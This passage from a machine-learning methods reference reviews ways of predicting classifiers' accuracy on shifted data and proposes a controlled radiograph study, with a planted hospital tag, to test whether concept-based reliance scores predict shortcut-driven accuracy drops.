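Most existing methods of predicting accuracy without labels fail on such subgroups. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods, including several that use the network's confidence, on 1,444 networks and 29 datasets. Their average rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.746 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but 0.059 on the worst groups of Waterbirds, 0.042 on those of CelebA and −0.248 on those of the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. Five of the methods still averaged 0.64 to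 0.79 on single classes of PACS, so small group size alone doesn't explain the failures.

One of the ten measures went from 0.980 on the corrupted images to −0.960 on Waterbirds. This measure compares the mix of classes that a network predicts with the mix in ordinary data. Every image in a worst group belongs to one class, so a network that classifies them all correctly predicts a very unusual mix and receives a low score. This probably explains most of the reversal. Any concept score that uses ordinary data as its reference could have the same weakness.

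Pairs of inputs that differ only in a shortcut give the cleanest measurement of how much a model relies on it. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is one such measurement. This method works only if someone knows the shortcut and can edit it.

Testing on data from new places requires no such knowledge. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with natural shifts, includes wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations, where the lighting, angle, background, vegetation and frequency of each animal all differ from the training data. Users face this kind of shift in practice, but any of these changes could cause a drop in accuracy, so a convincing study needs both kinds of test set.

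### A proposed study

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It uses hip radiographs, half of them with fractures, and a planted hospital tag that matches the label in 95% of the training images. The fractures should be easy enough to see that the tag adds only one or two percentage points of i.i.d. accuracy, which a pilot can check.

All networks train on the same radiographs, but some also train on switched copies, in which the tag is added if it was missing and removed if it was present. The share of radiographs with a switched copy is 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% or 100%. At 100%, the tag no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help a network. Four architectures, these five shares, three strengths of regularisation and ten seeds give 600 networks. A large number helps because with only 48 networks, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere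 from about 0.02 to 0.54.

The analysts compute the CAVs for "tag" and "fracture" using radiographs from other patients. In the balanced set of concept examples, every radiograph appears both with and without the tag, and half show a fracture. In the biased set, tag and fracture go together 95% of the time, as in training. The analysts repeat the process for both sets with a second group of patients, use the same number of examples for every network, and apply the usual checks on concept examples.

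For each network they record CAV accuracy, presence scores, sensitivities and TCAV scores on i.i.d. test images. The main measure, chosen in advance, is

reliance = (average sensitivity to the tag) / (average sensitivity to the fracture)

Dividing by the fracture sensitivity matters because two networks can give the same answers even when one has consistently larger outputs, and therefore larger gradients. When the fracture sensitivity is close to zero, the ratio is unstable, so the analysts should report its numerator and denominator separately. They deposit their scores and a predicted ranking of the networks before anyone sees results on shifted data.

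Only then do they test the networks on radiographs where the tag is independent of the label, on radiographs where the link is reversed, and on untagged radiographs from a hospital that supplied no training data. They also calculate worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of tag and fracture. For each outcome, they fit

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = b₀ + b₁·Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) + b₂·reliance + error

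on three architectures and predict the fourth. The score passes if including it makes these predictions clearly better. It should also rank networks correctly when they differ in one training choice, with the worst such case reported next to the average.

The hardest test is to compare networks that differ only in their seed. The share of switched copies affects both reliance and shifted accuracy, so a score that only reflected this share would still pass any test that compares networks trained with different shares. Testing the score on ten networks with the same share and different seeds rules this out, provided that their shifted accuracies differ by more than noise.

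A permutation test shuffles the scores among networks and can show how often chance alone would produce an equally good result. It needs at least a thousand shuffles. Banerjee and colleagues used ten for their circuit measure, so their p-value could not fall below 0.09.

The same data can test the claim about single inputs. If the claim holds, a network should be right more often on fracture radiographs with a higher presence score for "fracture" than on others where it is equally confident, even when the tag is reversed.

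A pilot on Teney and colleagues' slides would need little compute. Their retrained last layers share frozen features, so one CAV works for every classifier built on the same pretrained network, and each sensitivity takes one dot product. The TCAV scores would all be 0 or 1, so the pilot would test only sensitivity.

### Controls

The first baseline is sensitivity along directions learned from shuffled concept labels. If it predicts accuracy on shifted data as well as sensitivity along the concept's CAV does, the concept adds nothing to the prediction, and the score probably reflects the general size of the gradients. For CAV accuracy, the baseline is the accuracy of CAVs fitted to untrained copies of each network.

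A test must also compare the score with confidence-based predictors like those that Yu and colleagues tested, circuit measures such as those of Peng and colleagues, and accuracy on a small labelled sample from the new hospital. With 100 labelled radiographs, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most five percentage points. If a concept score predicts accuracy less precisely than that, a hospital that can label 100 images has little use for it, except to find out why the network fails.

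The last control uses a shortcut that the analysts do not learn about until they have deposited their predictions. A colleague adds a second mark linked to the label, such as a slight change in contrast, to the training images of half the networks. The colleague then prepares a further test set in which the mark is no longer linked to the label. There is little theoretical reason to expect scores for the tag and the fracture to predict the resulting drop in accuracy.

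Automatic searches could be given the same task. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers reveal shortcuts without requiring knowledge of the subject, and a secret mark would test this claim directly. The mark should not be too simple, since *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise mainly with simple shortcuts and often fail on shifted data.

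### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if a network generalises, if it uses the tag, if the CAV comes from biased examples, and if the score hardly responds to differences between networks. The last two are measurement faults, so they can occur with either kind of network. The TCAV scores are for the fracture class.

| Measurement | Network generalises | Network uses the tag | CAV is biased | Score is insensitive |
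|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the tag reversed | Close to i.i.d. accuracy | Far below i.i.d. accuracy | No prediction | No prediction |
| Answers when the tag is switched | Rarely change | Often change | No prediction | No prediction |
| Reliance, from balanced examples | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 | Differs from the value from biased examples | Similar in all networks |
| TCAV score for the tag, averaged over runs | About 0.5 | Near 1 | Near 1 even if the network ignores the tag | Similar in all networks |
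| CAV accuracy on balanced examples | High | High | Well below accuracy on biased examples | No prediction |
| Networks with equal i.i.d. accuracy | Low reliance, high shifted accuracy | High reliance, low shifted accuracy | Reliance predicts shifted accuracy better with balanced examples | Reliance predicts nothing with either set |

The result would be ambiguous if measured reliance on the tag were low but accuracy fell at the new hospital. The network might use a shortcut that nobody tested, the fractures there might be harder to see, or the tag's effect might be too abrupt for a gradient to detect. Changing the tag in individual images would settle only whether the last explanation is correct.

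A high score for the tag with no loss of accuracy is just as unclear. The tag may still predict the label in the new data, or the CAV may point partly towards fractures. A low score with good accuracy on the shifted data suggests that the model generalises, but the new data may not have tested the shortcut.

If the score predicts accuracy for the planted tag but not at the new hospital, natural shortcuts may be too diffuse for a single direction to capture, or the drop in accuracy there may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Matching the new hospital's patients on recorded variables, as Badgeley and colleagues did, would help to tell these two explanations apart.
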